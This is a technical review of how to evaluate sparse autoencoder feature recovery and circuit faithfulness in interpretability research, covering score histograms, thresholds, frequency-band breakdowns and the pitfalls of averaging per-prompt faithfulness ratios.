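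No SAE recovered all the features, and no latent met the criterion for a merged pair. At a threshold of 0.95, the average share of features with a latent of their own was at most 3.6% in each of the ten settings. The median best-match cosine ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, while chance is about 0.34 with 256 latents and 0.37 with 512. At least half of the features therefore had a latent that pointed partly towards them but still missed by a wide margin. If all the features without their own latent had been at chance, the median would have been at chance too. Plascencia calls this pattern of partial matches the diffuse phase.

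Reconstruction was still almost perfect, with the largest average squared error about a thousandth of the activations' squared length. This is probably because an average of 75 to 123 latents fired on each activation, compared with four to eight true features. Each activation has only 64 values, so an SAE with that many active latents can easily rebuild it from the wrong directions.

Plascencia trained for twice as many updates in the setting with the highest median, but the median rose only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 fits used a more standard training procedure and covered all 165 combinations in the original plan. None of them produced a full recovery either, and the matched share never exceeded 4.6%.

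These SAEs failed at sparsity as well as at recovery, so they are a poor guide to designs that cap the number of active latents. Korznikov and colleagues did hold their SAEs to the true number, but on data where all features were equally common, only three of 3,200 features scored above 0.8 with one of the capped designs. Plascencia's experiment still shows that an evaluator can't assume the scores will form two peaks. Two dictionaries can both have 3.6% coverage even if the remaining features score 0.7 in one and 0.35 in the other.

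The 2023 scores compare one dictionary with another, while Plascencia's compare a dictionary with the true features. Two clean peaks in the scores between dictionaries are evidence that some directions are reproducible, but they don't prove that those directions are the model's features.

### What medians, quantiles and tests for two peaks detect

Comparing dozens of SAEs requires summarizing each histogram in a few numbers. The table gives four common summaries for three dictionaries in the 100-dimensional setting: one with random directions, one that recovers 8% of features with a score of 0.95 and scores at chance on the rest, and one that scores 0.40 on every feature.

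| | Random | 8% found | Every feature at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Median | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 10th percentile | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Coverage at 0.8 | 0% | 8% | 0% |

The median is almost the same for the random dictionary as for the one that found 8% of the features, and it would stay close to chance until nearly half were found. It is useful for the opposite case, a diffuse dictionary, because it describes the typical feature. A low quantile such as the 10th percentile shows when a minority of features fail, which the median hides. But once more than 10% of features are at chance, it can't distinguish a dictionary that missed 15% from one that missed 90%.

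Several summary statistics together can narrow down how the scores are distributed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports three for each layer when it compares two training runs. At layer 4, the mean cosine was 0.936, the median was 0.961, and 84.6% of features reached 0.9. The mean is below the median, which suggests a tail of weaker matches. The other 15.4% of features must average at least 0.58, because the 84.6% would contribute only 0.846 to the mean even if they all scored 1. A small group of features could therefore still be at chance, but not a large one.

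Hartigan's dip test checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the scores and that of the closest single-peaked distribution (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025, *Z-Dip*). The test compares this gap with the gaps found in samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, the flattest single-peaked distribution. It doesn't require choosing a bin width or assuming a particular shape for the peaks.

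The dip test's main weakness here is that it can miss small groups. The dip is proportional to the test statistic of an excess-mass test, as *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (2016) notes, so it depends on how much of the distribution sits in the second peak. For a small group far from the others, the dip is at most about half the group's share. With 8% of features found, it is around 0.04, which is easy to detect among 3,200 features but probably not among 100, where uniform samples often produce dips nearly as large. If only 1% were found, the dip would be at most 0.005, too small to stand out even among 3,200. *A likelihood ratio test for circular multimodality* (2024) gives an example with circular data in which an excess-mass test missed a very small second peak and a likelihood-ratio test did better. The coverage curve would clearly show such a small group as a low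 shelf extending to high thresholds.

Overlapping peaks are also hard to detect. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* describes a simulation with two equal normal distributions and 31,000 points in all. The dip test became significant only when the two centres were about 2.4 standard deviations apart. A non-significant result is correct below two standard deviations, because the sum of two equal normal curves has a single peak up to that distance.

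Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because with tens of thousands of scores the dip test can reject the hypothesis of a single peak over a trivial dent. Di Martino and colleagues propose the Z-Dip, which standardises the dip by subtracting the mean dip of uniform samples of the same size and dividing by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of sample size when there is only one peak, but their analysis shows that with two peaks the Z-Dip grows with the square root of the sample size, so a dictionary four times as large would score about twice as high for the same split. The raw dip is the better measure of how large the split is, because it settles at a fixed value as the sample grows. The Z-Dip or a p-value can be reported beside it to show significance.

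A mixture model gives more detail than the dip test. It fits two bell curves to the scores and estimates the centre, width and share of each, which gives the size of the found group. It is also more sensitive. When *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (2010) applied both methods to the same astronomical data, the dip test gave 90% confidence in two groups and the mixture model gave 99.998%. But the mixture model assumes that each group is normally distributed. According to *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a single skewed group will generally fit better as two bell curves than as one. Best-match cosines carry this risk because chance scores have a longer tail on the right and good scores pile up against the limit of 1. Since the chance distribution is known, an evaluator can use F(x)^M for the lower group instead of a bell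 curve and estimate only the upper group and its share.

No single statistic is reliable for every distribution shape. *Good things peak in pairs* finds this for the dip test and the bimodality coefficient, a simpler index for which values above 0.555 count as two-peaked, and recommends using both and looking at the plot. Neither test can tell a dictionary that recovers everything from one that recovers nothing, because the scores have a single peak in both cases, so the plot also needs a line showing the chance score.

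### Choosing a threshold

Published cosine thresholds range from 0.7 to 0.96. The difference is larger than it looks, because a latent with cosine c to a feature, even when scaled as well as possible, leaves 1 − c² of the feature's squared length unexplained.

| Cosine threshold | Angle | Squared length left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 46° | 51% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 36% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% |

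All four thresholds are far above chance in every setting considered here, so comparing them with chance doesn't show which to use. How much the choice matters depends on the shape of the histogram. If it has two well-separated peaks, any threshold in the gap gives almost the same coverage. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows this with a different score, how often an SAE selects each latent. In the trained SAE, most latents were rarely used and a minority were heavily used, whichever threshold was chosen. In a control model with one peak around the average rate, almost no latents fell below a tenth of that rate, but 18% fell below half of it.

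Plascencia's diffuse dictionaries behave like the control. In the setting with the highest median, 0.5% of features had a match at a threshold of 0.95 and 9% had one at 0.90, so reporting only the stricter figure would make the SAE look eighteen times worse than reporting only the looser one. With 512 latents, coverage rose from 3.6% at 0.95 to 13.4% at 0.90. The count at 0.95 required a separate latent for each feature and the count at 0.90 did not, but random directions in 64 dimensions are almost never close enough to share a latent at either threshold.

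Even when the scores form two peaks, the threshold has to fall in the gap between them. If the 8% of features that were found in the earlier example had scores spread evenly around 0.95, a threshold of 0.95 would count half of them as missed, while 0.8 would count them all as found. There may also be no upper peak. In synthetic tests with 256 features in 48 dimensions, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* reports a clear peak of successes only when no feature shared more than about 6% of its occurrences with any other feature. Its threshold of 0.946 suits data that produce such a peak and would be arbitrary for other data.

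Where the histogram has no gap, the threshold has to depend on what the user plans to do with the latents. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows how to calibrate one. Li trained SAEs on two image models, removed a latent's contribution from the activations, and measured how the model's output changed. Li then did the same with its closest counterpart from an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change.

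In a separate development setting, the thresholds that best predicted a pass were cosines of at least 0.96 for the decoder directions and 0.71 for the encoder directions. Li then applied these thresholds unchanged to three new settings, where they predicted the result wrongly for at most 3.4% of pairs. A looser threshold of 0.7 for both cosines would have been misleading, since 208 of the 512 pairs above it in one setting failed the test. Chance is unlikely to explain the passes, because in each setting all 3,200 pairs that matched a latent to one with a random direction failed.

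A formula in the same paper helps to explain why the decoder threshold is so high. Measured at the layer where the edit takes place, the relative error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between their strengths across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The best possible r is c × ρ, which leaves an error of 1 − c²ρ². To keep this within 25%, c × ρ must be at least 0.87. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 therefore fails at that layer even if it fires at exactly the right times, and one with a cosine of 0.96 still needs ρ to be at least 0.90.

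The same limit applies to a latent compared with a true feature, so a threshold of 0.8 is too low for removing the feature by ablating the latent. It can be adequate for making a shortlist of latents to inspect, because a somewhat misaligned latent may still fire at the right times. For general use, reporting coverage at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 shows how much the result depends on the threshold. The three figures will be similar if few features score between 0.8 and 0.95, and very different if many do.

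## Breaking recovery down by how often a feature occurs

The features an SAE misses tend to be rare, because training minimises squared error and a rare feature contributes little to it. An evaluator who knows how often each feature occurs can split the recovery score by frequency to see where recovery fails.

### How squared error weights features

Suppose an SAE leaves out one feature and reconstructs everything else. The omission costs nothing on activations where the feature is absent. Where the feature is present, it costs the square of the feature's strength. The average cost is therefore

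error from omitting a feature ≈ firing probability × mean squared strength when present.

Missing a feature of strength 1 that occurs in 1% of activations adds about 0.01 to the mean squared error. Missing an equally strong feature that occurs in 0.001% adds about a thousandth as much. These figures are approximate because feature directions overlap, so other latents can partly compensate for the missing feature. Explained variance uses the same squared errors, so it weights features in the same way.

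Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out what an SAE should learn under this weighting. They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that features are orthogonal, so training only has to divide a fixed number of latents among the features. In the simplest case, where every feature has strength 1, a feature without a latent adds 1 to the loss when it fires, and a feature with one adds only λ, the sparsity penalty. A latent for a feature with firing probability p therefore reduces the expected loss by p × (1 − λ), and the best use of N latents is to cover the N most frequent features.

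The benefit of each additional latent can shrink very quickly. In one of their simulations, a feature's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.5. If all features were equally strong, the 1,000 most frequent would account for about 98% of the variance, no matter how many others there were.

A feature's contribution is its frequency times the square of its strength, so a feature that is ten times as strong can be a hundred times rarer and still count equally. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) uses synthetic data that separate the effects of frequency and strength. Features in one group fire on 2% of activations with a typical strength of 1.0, and features in another fire on 20% with a typical strength of 0.2. Each feature in the first group contributes 0.02 × 1.0² = 0.02 and each in the second contributes 0.20 × 0.2² = 0.008, so the rarer features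 count two and a half times as much. The paper reports recovery separately for each combination of frequency and strength.

Language models can have a far more extreme imbalance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that a few enormous activation values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. An SAE that reproduced this direction perfectly but missed a third of the remaining variance would still explain 99.97% of the total. One dictionary in the paper explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Removing the component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards cut the error on the rest of the activation by up to 33.9%. An evaluator who can't retrain the SAE can at least compute explained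 variance without that direction.

### The same SAEs on equal and unequal frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues ran their synthetic test of 3,200 features in 100 dimensions on two datasets that differ only in how often the features occur. Every feature's strength follows the same distribution, so its weight in the squared error depends only on its frequency. In the first dataset, every feature fires with probability 0.625%. In the second, the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 (once in about 316,000 activations) to 10^−1.2 (once in 16). The second dataset's long tail of rare features imitates what researchers see in language-model SAEs.

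Each of the four trained designs had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature, and a target of 20 active at a time. TopK keeps the 20 strongest latents on each activation. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch, and JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold for firing. The fourth design, Matryoshka, has nested portions.

When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When frequencies were unequal, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent, and the other three recovered 7–9%. Matryoshka found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

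The distribution of probabilities shows how much of the data these features cover. It spans 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent fraction q of the features accounts for

share of all firings ≈ 1 − 10^(−4.3q).

For q = 0.09 this gives 59%, and for q = 0.43 it gives 99%. A researcher can therefore report the same result as 9% of features or as 59% of firings.

An SAE that reconstructed the most frequent 9% of features perfectly and ignored the rest would explain about 59% of the variance. The three weaker designs explained 71%, so at least 12 percentage points must have come from reconstructing rarer features with the wrong directions. TopK had directions for features that produce up to 99% of firings, but it explained no more variance than the others, so explained variance did not distinguish its dictionary from their very different ones. Most of TopK's remaining error probably comes from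 the encoder, which must identify which 20 of 3,200 overlapping features are present from only 100 numbers.

A frequency cutoff for each design would explain the results on both datasets. If an SAE recovers features strictly in order of frequency, recovering 9% of them implies a cutoff at a firing probability of about 2.6%, and recovering 43% implies one at about 0.09%. Features in the equal-frequency dataset all fire with a probability of 0.625%, between the two cutoffs, so they would be too rare for the three weaker designs but common enough for TopK. This is a rough reading, because the features competing with any given feature also change between the datasets. Korznikov and colleagues themselves attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

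The test is artificial in ways that affect its scores. Its features fire independently, and Korznikov and colleagues expect that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. It is also crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. When they ran the same designs on SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents, the mean best-match score was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, while explained variance ranged from 77% to 90%. Matryoshka came last, although it had ranked first in the benchmark's original runs, so the ranking seems to depend on training settings and the recovery measure. TopK's lead may not carry over to language models, since on real activations it scored about the same as baselines with frozen random parts.

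### How to report recovery by frequency band

A breakdown by frequency needs little beyond the per-feature scores that an evaluator already has:

1. Measure each feature's firing probability and mean squared strength on the evaluation data.
2. Sort the features into bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale, such as one band for each factor of ten.
3. For each band, give the number of features, the share recovered and an interval for that share.
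4. Add the share of all firings, or of the variance, that the band accounts for.
5. State the frequency at which recovery falls below half.

The table applies this to Korznikov and colleagues' unequal dataset. The counts are expected values under their distribution. The last two columns show what recovery would be if an SAE found exactly the most frequent 9% or 43% of the features.

| Firing probability | Features | Share of firings | Recovery if the top 9% are found | Recovery if the top 43% are found |
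|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 6.3% | 595 | 84% | 48% | 100% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 744 | 14% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 744 | 1.4% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 744 | 0.14% | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.001% | 372 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

More than half of the features fall in the bottom three bands, which together produce less than 2% of the firings, so no score weighted by firings could show whether an SAE had found any of the features in those bands.

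Intervals matter because some bands will hold few features. If an SAE recovers 12 of the 40 features in a band, the estimate is 30%, and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 18% to 45%. When it recovers none of n features, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Plascencia applies this formula to whole training runs. The upper limit on the rate of full recovery is 1.49% when none of 200 runs achieves it, but 13.91% when none of the 20 runs of a single setting does. Recovering none of the 20 features in a frequency band is equally weak evidence that the SAE never finds features of that frequency. These intervals also treat features as independent, although features in one dictionary compete for latents. Training several SAEs with different seeds and showing how much their results vary gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

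An evaluator can estimate the half-recovery frequency by fitting a logistic curve to the found-or-missed results, with log frequency as the predictor. This number carries over more easily from one experiment to another than overall coverage, which depends on how many rare features the experimenter included. If Korznikov and colleagues had stopped their distribution at 10^−3.5 instead of 10^−5.5, and the cutoff had stayed at 2.6%, coverage would have been 17% instead of 9%, with no change in what the SAE could find.

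Peng and colleagues use a stricter summary in their simulations. They rank the features by frequency and find the largest n for which the SAE has recovered at least 90% of the n most common features. This suits a claim such as "the SAE has the 500 most common features", but a few misses among the most common features can greatly reduce n.

The frequency bands should be based on the true features, because grouping latents by how often they fire leaves out every feature without a latent. Unlike a best-match cosine, scores based on firing, such as F1, also need each feature to occur often enough in the test set. In a test set of a million activations, a feature with a probability of 10^−5.5 would appear about three times, which is too few to measure recall.

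Rare features may also differ from common ones in other ways. In Plascencia's data, an ordinary feature fires once in 32 activations, while a child feature that depends on its parent fires once in 1,024. Poor recovery of the children could come from their rarity or from their dependence on the parent. Plascencia recommends a control with matched frequencies to separate the two. When feature strengths vary widely, a second breakdown, by firing probability times mean squared strength, can show whether the squared error explains the misses better than frequency does.

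### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence for a frequency threshold in a large language model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. All three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

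To test coverage, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The model could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE.

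Templeton and colleagues then repeated the test on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100–200 concepts in each category. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. A concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. For the largest SAE, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves showing how likely a concept was to have a latent roughly coincided for all three SAEs.

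By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Because dead latents don't help, its threshold should be only about 11 times lower.

The test has some weaknesses as a measure of recovery. Searching for a name, such as that of the element lead, also finds the word's other meanings. The test relied on a human's judgment of explanations written by a model. It also considered only five latents per concept, so it could have missed a suitable latent that fired more weakly. An SAE can also represent a concept through a combination of broader latents. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for New York State would together pick out New York City. The threshold therefore concerns whether a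 concept has its own latent, not whether the information survives in the reconstruction.

Images provide a small example of the same problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looks for latents that match labelled attributes in bird photographs. Very few birds in the dataset have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved with the latent matched to that attribute showed it. The paper attributes this to a lack of training examples.

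### When reconstruction can recover features at all

Peng and colleagues' recovery principle gives a mathematical version of the frequency threshold. Let T(m) be the sum of the firing probabilities of all features beyond the m most frequent. Under the theorem's assumptions, a dictionary with m latents recovers every feature whose firing probability p satisfies

p ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature is safe if it occurs often compared with everything the dictionary has no room for, taken together. This is a demanding condition. If firing probability falls with the square of rank and C happened to be 1, the theorem would guarantee only about the 100 most frequent features for a dictionary of 10,000 latents. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger fraction in simulations, so they regard the bound as loose.

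The theorem applies only when the reconstruction error is close to the best possible. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, the dictionary had room for every feature, so T(m) was zero and the best possible error was close to zero. Their SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained, which is far from that optimum. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict their result, but it also doesn't guarantee anything about an SAE with a large error of unknown origin.

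Better optimisation might not be enough to recover features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the objective itself can favour merged or split features, even with unlimited data. Recovery then depends on how features occur together, and is easier when a single feature dominates many of the activations. The paper also shows that a learned feature can have the correct direction but fire incorrectly, or fire correctly with the wrong direction, so a frequency breakdown based on cosines may give different results from one based on F1.

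*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how features that occur together can hide one another. Suppose two features point in exactly opposite directions, with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The activation contains only the difference, 0.2. In the paper's solution for the SAE, the first feature shrinks to 0.2 and the second vanishes. This can't happen when only one feature is active, and the paper proves that an SAE can recover everything in the limit where features become extremely sparse.

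Rarity therefore helps recovery when all features are rare, but it hurts a feature that is much rarer than the rest. In the example, if each feature independently fires on 20% of activations, the second is active on 20% of the first one's occurrences. If each fires on 1% of activations, that overlap falls to 1%.

Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted SAE, which multiplies the error in each activation dimension by a weight before squaring it, with smaller weights for dimensions that mix more features. They report that this makes the latents more interpretable, but the weighting doesn't correct for how often features occur, because the weights apply to dimensions, not features. Weighting rare features more heavily would require knowing when they are present, which is what the SAE is supposed to discover.

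*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* addresses frequency more directly, with a training method that sets different target firing rates for different groups of latents. The method adjusts each latent's bias, which controls how easily the latent fires. In principle, this reserves some latents for rare features. A simplified version is proven to recover all features when the data follow the paper's statistical model.

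A larger dictionary usually reaches rarer features, but Michaud and colleagues describe a case in which most of the extra latents go to features that are not single directions. The day of the week, for example, could lie on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its error by covering such a shape with more latents, each responsible for a smaller piece. In one simulation with a single common feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. In their toy experiments, the effect disappeared when the points also varied in distance from the centre, which may be more realistic.

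### Whether rare features matter

A score weighted by frequency may still be preferable for some purposes. Missing a feature that appears once in 300,000 tokens hardly changes a description of what a model does on typical text. An unweighted score can also be arbitrary, because experimenters can lower it by adding more rare features to the synthetic data. An SAE may also still represent a rare concept through several broader latents, as in the New York City example.

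These points justify using a weighted score to describe typical behaviour, but rare features still matter. A service that processed a billion tokens a day would encounter a feature with a firing probability of 10^−5.5 about 3,000 times daily. The harm from missing a feature also depends on what it represents. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, biological weapons and backdoors in code. Such features are probably much rarer in ordinary text than features for punctuation or common nouns, but an auditor would care about them far more.

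The evaluator can make the choice explicit by giving each feature a weight w:

weighted coverage = (sum of w over recovered features) / (sum of w over all features).

If an SAE found only the most frequent 9% of features in the unequal dataset, its recovery score is 9% when all features are weighted equally and 59% when they are weighted by firing probability. A safety audit would need weights based on how much harm missing each feature would do, and these are hard to agree on. Listing the features that matter most and reporting whether the SAE recovered each one avoids the need for weights.

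A feature's frequency also depends on the data. Peng and colleagues' theorem uses the feature's probability in the SAE's training data, so adding text in which a rare feature is common should make that feature easier to recover. Their experiments on embedding models support this indirectly. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions, and features common in both datasets were more likely to match. An auditor interested in biological weapons could therefore train an SAE on text that includes a lot of biology and measure recovery on similar text.

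This remedy works only if the model represents the feature clearly. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether their threshold came from the SAE's training data or the model's, because the two were so similar. If a concept was too rare for the model to learn well, adding more examples of it to the SAE's training data wouldn't help.

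## Scoring a circuit one prompt at a time

Unlike a best-match cosine, which can't exceed 1, faithfulness can exceed 100%, because a circuit may favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. When researchers average over prompts, scores above 100% can cancel scores below it, so a circuit can average close to 100% even if its scores on most prompts are far from 100%.

### Averaging before or after dividing

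Researchers who compute normalised faithfulness over many prompts can average first and divide afterwards, or the other way round:

ratio of means = mean of (circuit − empty) / mean of (model − empty)

mean of ratios = mean of [(circuit − empty) / (model − empty)]

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averages each of the three scores over the dataset and then computes a ratio from the averages. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) computes a ratio for each sentence and then averages the ratios. Both papers cite Marks and colleagues for their definition of faithfulness, so two faithfulness scores may not be comparable even if they cite the same source.

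Four invented prompts show how much the two averages can differ. The scores are logit differences, and the empty circuit scores 0 on every prompt.

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio | Gap (circuit − model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 100% | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 150% | +2.0 |
| Prompt 3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% | −2.0 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,100% | +1.0 |

The ratio of means is 13.1 / 12.1, or 108%. The mean of ratios is 350%. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the signs, is 1.25.

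The errors on prompts 2 and 3 cancel in both averages. Without prompt 4, the ratio of means and the mean of ratios would each be 100%, the same as for a perfect circuit, even though the circuit is off by half on two of the three prompts. Prompt 4 dominates the mean of ratios because the model's score on it is so close to zero. It contributes 1,100 of the 1,400 percentage points in the sum of the ratios, although its gap is only half as large as the gap on prompt 2.

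The ratio of means is a weighted average of the per-prompt ratios, where each prompt's weight is its share of the model's total effect (the model's score minus the empty circuit's). Prompts 1 to 3 each have a weight of 33%, and prompt 4 has less than 1%. In the mean of ratios, every prompt has a weight of 25%.

Overshooting can point to a real gap in the circuit. Hsu and colleagues explain that some of a model's heads raise the right answer's score and others lower it. A circuit that leaves out some of the heads that lower it will give the right answer a higher score than the model does.

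Hanna and Mueller gave this kind of explanation for one of their own results. They studied how Pythia-70m, a very small language model, reads sentences with two possible structures. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, or with "was" if the bill is the subject of a new clause. Their circuits had a faithfulness of 0.20 on one type of sentence and 3.48 on another. They suspected that the second circuit lacked many of the features that favour the comma. When they included more features, faithfulness moved slowly, though not steadily, towards 1, which supports their explanation. But the dataset has only 24 sentences of each type, so the average would also be 3.48 if one sentence scored about 60 and the other 23 scored exactly 1. The 24 separate ratios would show which explanation is right.

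Cancellation is especially risky when the average decides which circuit to keep. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits that detect arithmetic errors. They added edges (connections between components) 20 at a time and stopped once the mean of ratios lay between 99% and 101%. A circuit that scores 150% on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half would pass this test. They also kept only prompts on which the model gave the desired answer, but this filter still allows prompts where the model barely prefers that answer.

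The ratio of means is less vulnerable to small denominators, but they can still distort it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how much their faithfulness scores depended on the choice of test prompts. They drew two random resamples of the same 200 prompts, compared the two scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. On the median of 49 test sets, 95% of the comparisons differed by at most 5.6 percentage points. On one further test set, that limit was about 122 points, because the full model and the empty circuit had almost the same average score. They excluded that test set from their analysis, which seems right because no faithfulness score on it would mean much.

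### The IOI circuit on single prompts

The concern about single prompts comes from Miller and colleagues, who re-examined the IOI circuit. The published figure of 87% is a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues averaged the per-prompt ratios instead, the score was substantially higher. Several other choices also changed it:

- Ablating individual edges gave higher scores than ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues also respected the token positions in the circuit's definition, the median was well above 100%. They found this troubling because that test matches the original hypothesis most closely.
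- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating outside components at every token position, and ignoring the positions in the circuit's definition, lowered the score.
- The circuit did better when the right name came second ("When Peter and Anna arrived at the park, Peter...") than when it came first.
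- The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template.

Miller and colleagues point out that a different test might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit, and so to a different account of how the model does the task.

The scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, even with one fixed method. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the scores, was up to 50 percentage points wide. On a few prompts, the score was tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little across prompts, because otherwise researchers may have partly optimised the circuit to balance very high scores against very low ones. They recommend evaluating both the average and the worst case.

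The most extreme scores are what one would expect from dividing by the model's logit difference, which can be close to zero. GPT-2 small's logit difference on this task averages 3.56 but is negative on about 0.7% of prompts. If the differences follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.45, and roughly three prompts in 1,000 have a difference within 0.1 of zero. On such a prompt, a circuit that is off by one logit scores at least 1,000 percentage points above or below 100%.

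Testing more prompts wouldn't solve this. The average of 1/|x| over a bell curve that includes zero is infinite. Unless the circuit's errors shrink along with the model's logit difference, the mean of ratios never converges, because occasional prompts with tiny denominators keep shifting it.

### Why some prompts score so badly

In a reply, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that this variation between prompts is largely benign. They trace the extreme scores to the metric rather than to faults in the circuits.

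They compare each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for the opposite answer. In their main example, GPT-2 small has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. A prompt might begin "The keys from the cabinets" and its corrupted version "The key from the cabinets". The metric is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones, and the model's effect is the change in this metric between the two versions. From this they define

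faithfulness = circuit's effect / model's effect

unfaithfulness = |1 − faithfulness|

so that 0 is the best possible unfaithfulness.

An obvious explanation for the variation is that a circuit found by averaging over many prompts is a compromise, which suits some prompts better than others. Wu and colleagues tested this by finding a separate circuit for each prompt, always with a target of 826 edges. The variation persisted. Most prompts with the same sentence structure had a low unfaithfulness, but one, which they call sample 78, had a score near 20. (They also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so they analysed each template separately.)

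Across prompts, unfaithfulness tended to rise as the size of the model's effect fell. For this task, very high unfaithfulness requires a small effect. The metric is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the circuit's value can differ from the model's by at most 2. An unfaithfulness of 20 therefore requires an effect of size 0.1 or less.

Wu and colleagues then looked at the unnormalised gap, which is the absolute difference between the circuit's metric and the model's. This gap showed the opposite trend and tended to be larger where the model's effect was larger. The prompts with the worst ratios were therefore generally not the ones where the circuit's output differed most from the model's.

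Wu and colleagues repeated these checks on subject-verb agreement, IOI and a year-comparison task, using circuits of many sizes in two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Small effects were still consistently linked to high unfaithfulness. Among the statistically significant results, the only exceptions were a few cases with very small circuits. The evidence on the unnormalised gap is more mixed. In the year task, the gap first rises with the model's effect and then falls, so they tested the trend only on the lower 70% of each template's range of effects. One exception to the trend was a template with just 11 prompts. The results do support the weaker claim that prompts with small effects don't generally have large gaps, which is enough for the argument about extreme ratios.

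Wu and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which they call selective contribution scaling. Their method scores every edge by its contribution to the model's effect, and the circuit is roughly the set of edges with the largest scores. When the effect is smaller, the contributions of the most important edges shrink a lot, while those of the many minor edges hardly change. A circuit with a fixed number of edges then accounts for a smaller share of the total.

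For example, suppose that on one prompt the edges in the circuit contribute 3.6 and all the others together contribute 0.4. The model's effect is 4.0, and the circuit recovers 90% of it. On a second prompt, the circuit's edges contribute only 0.2 and the others 0.3. The effect is 0.5, and the circuit recovers 40%. The ratio is much worse on the second prompt, although the gap has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3. (Contributions in a real model don't simply add up like this once some edges are ablated.)

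### The pessimistic score

A single prompt's score can also change erratically as the circuit grows, although one would expect a circuit that includes more of the model to behave more like it. For sample 78, unfaithfulness was 0.267 in a circuit with 31 edges but around 80 in a larger one.

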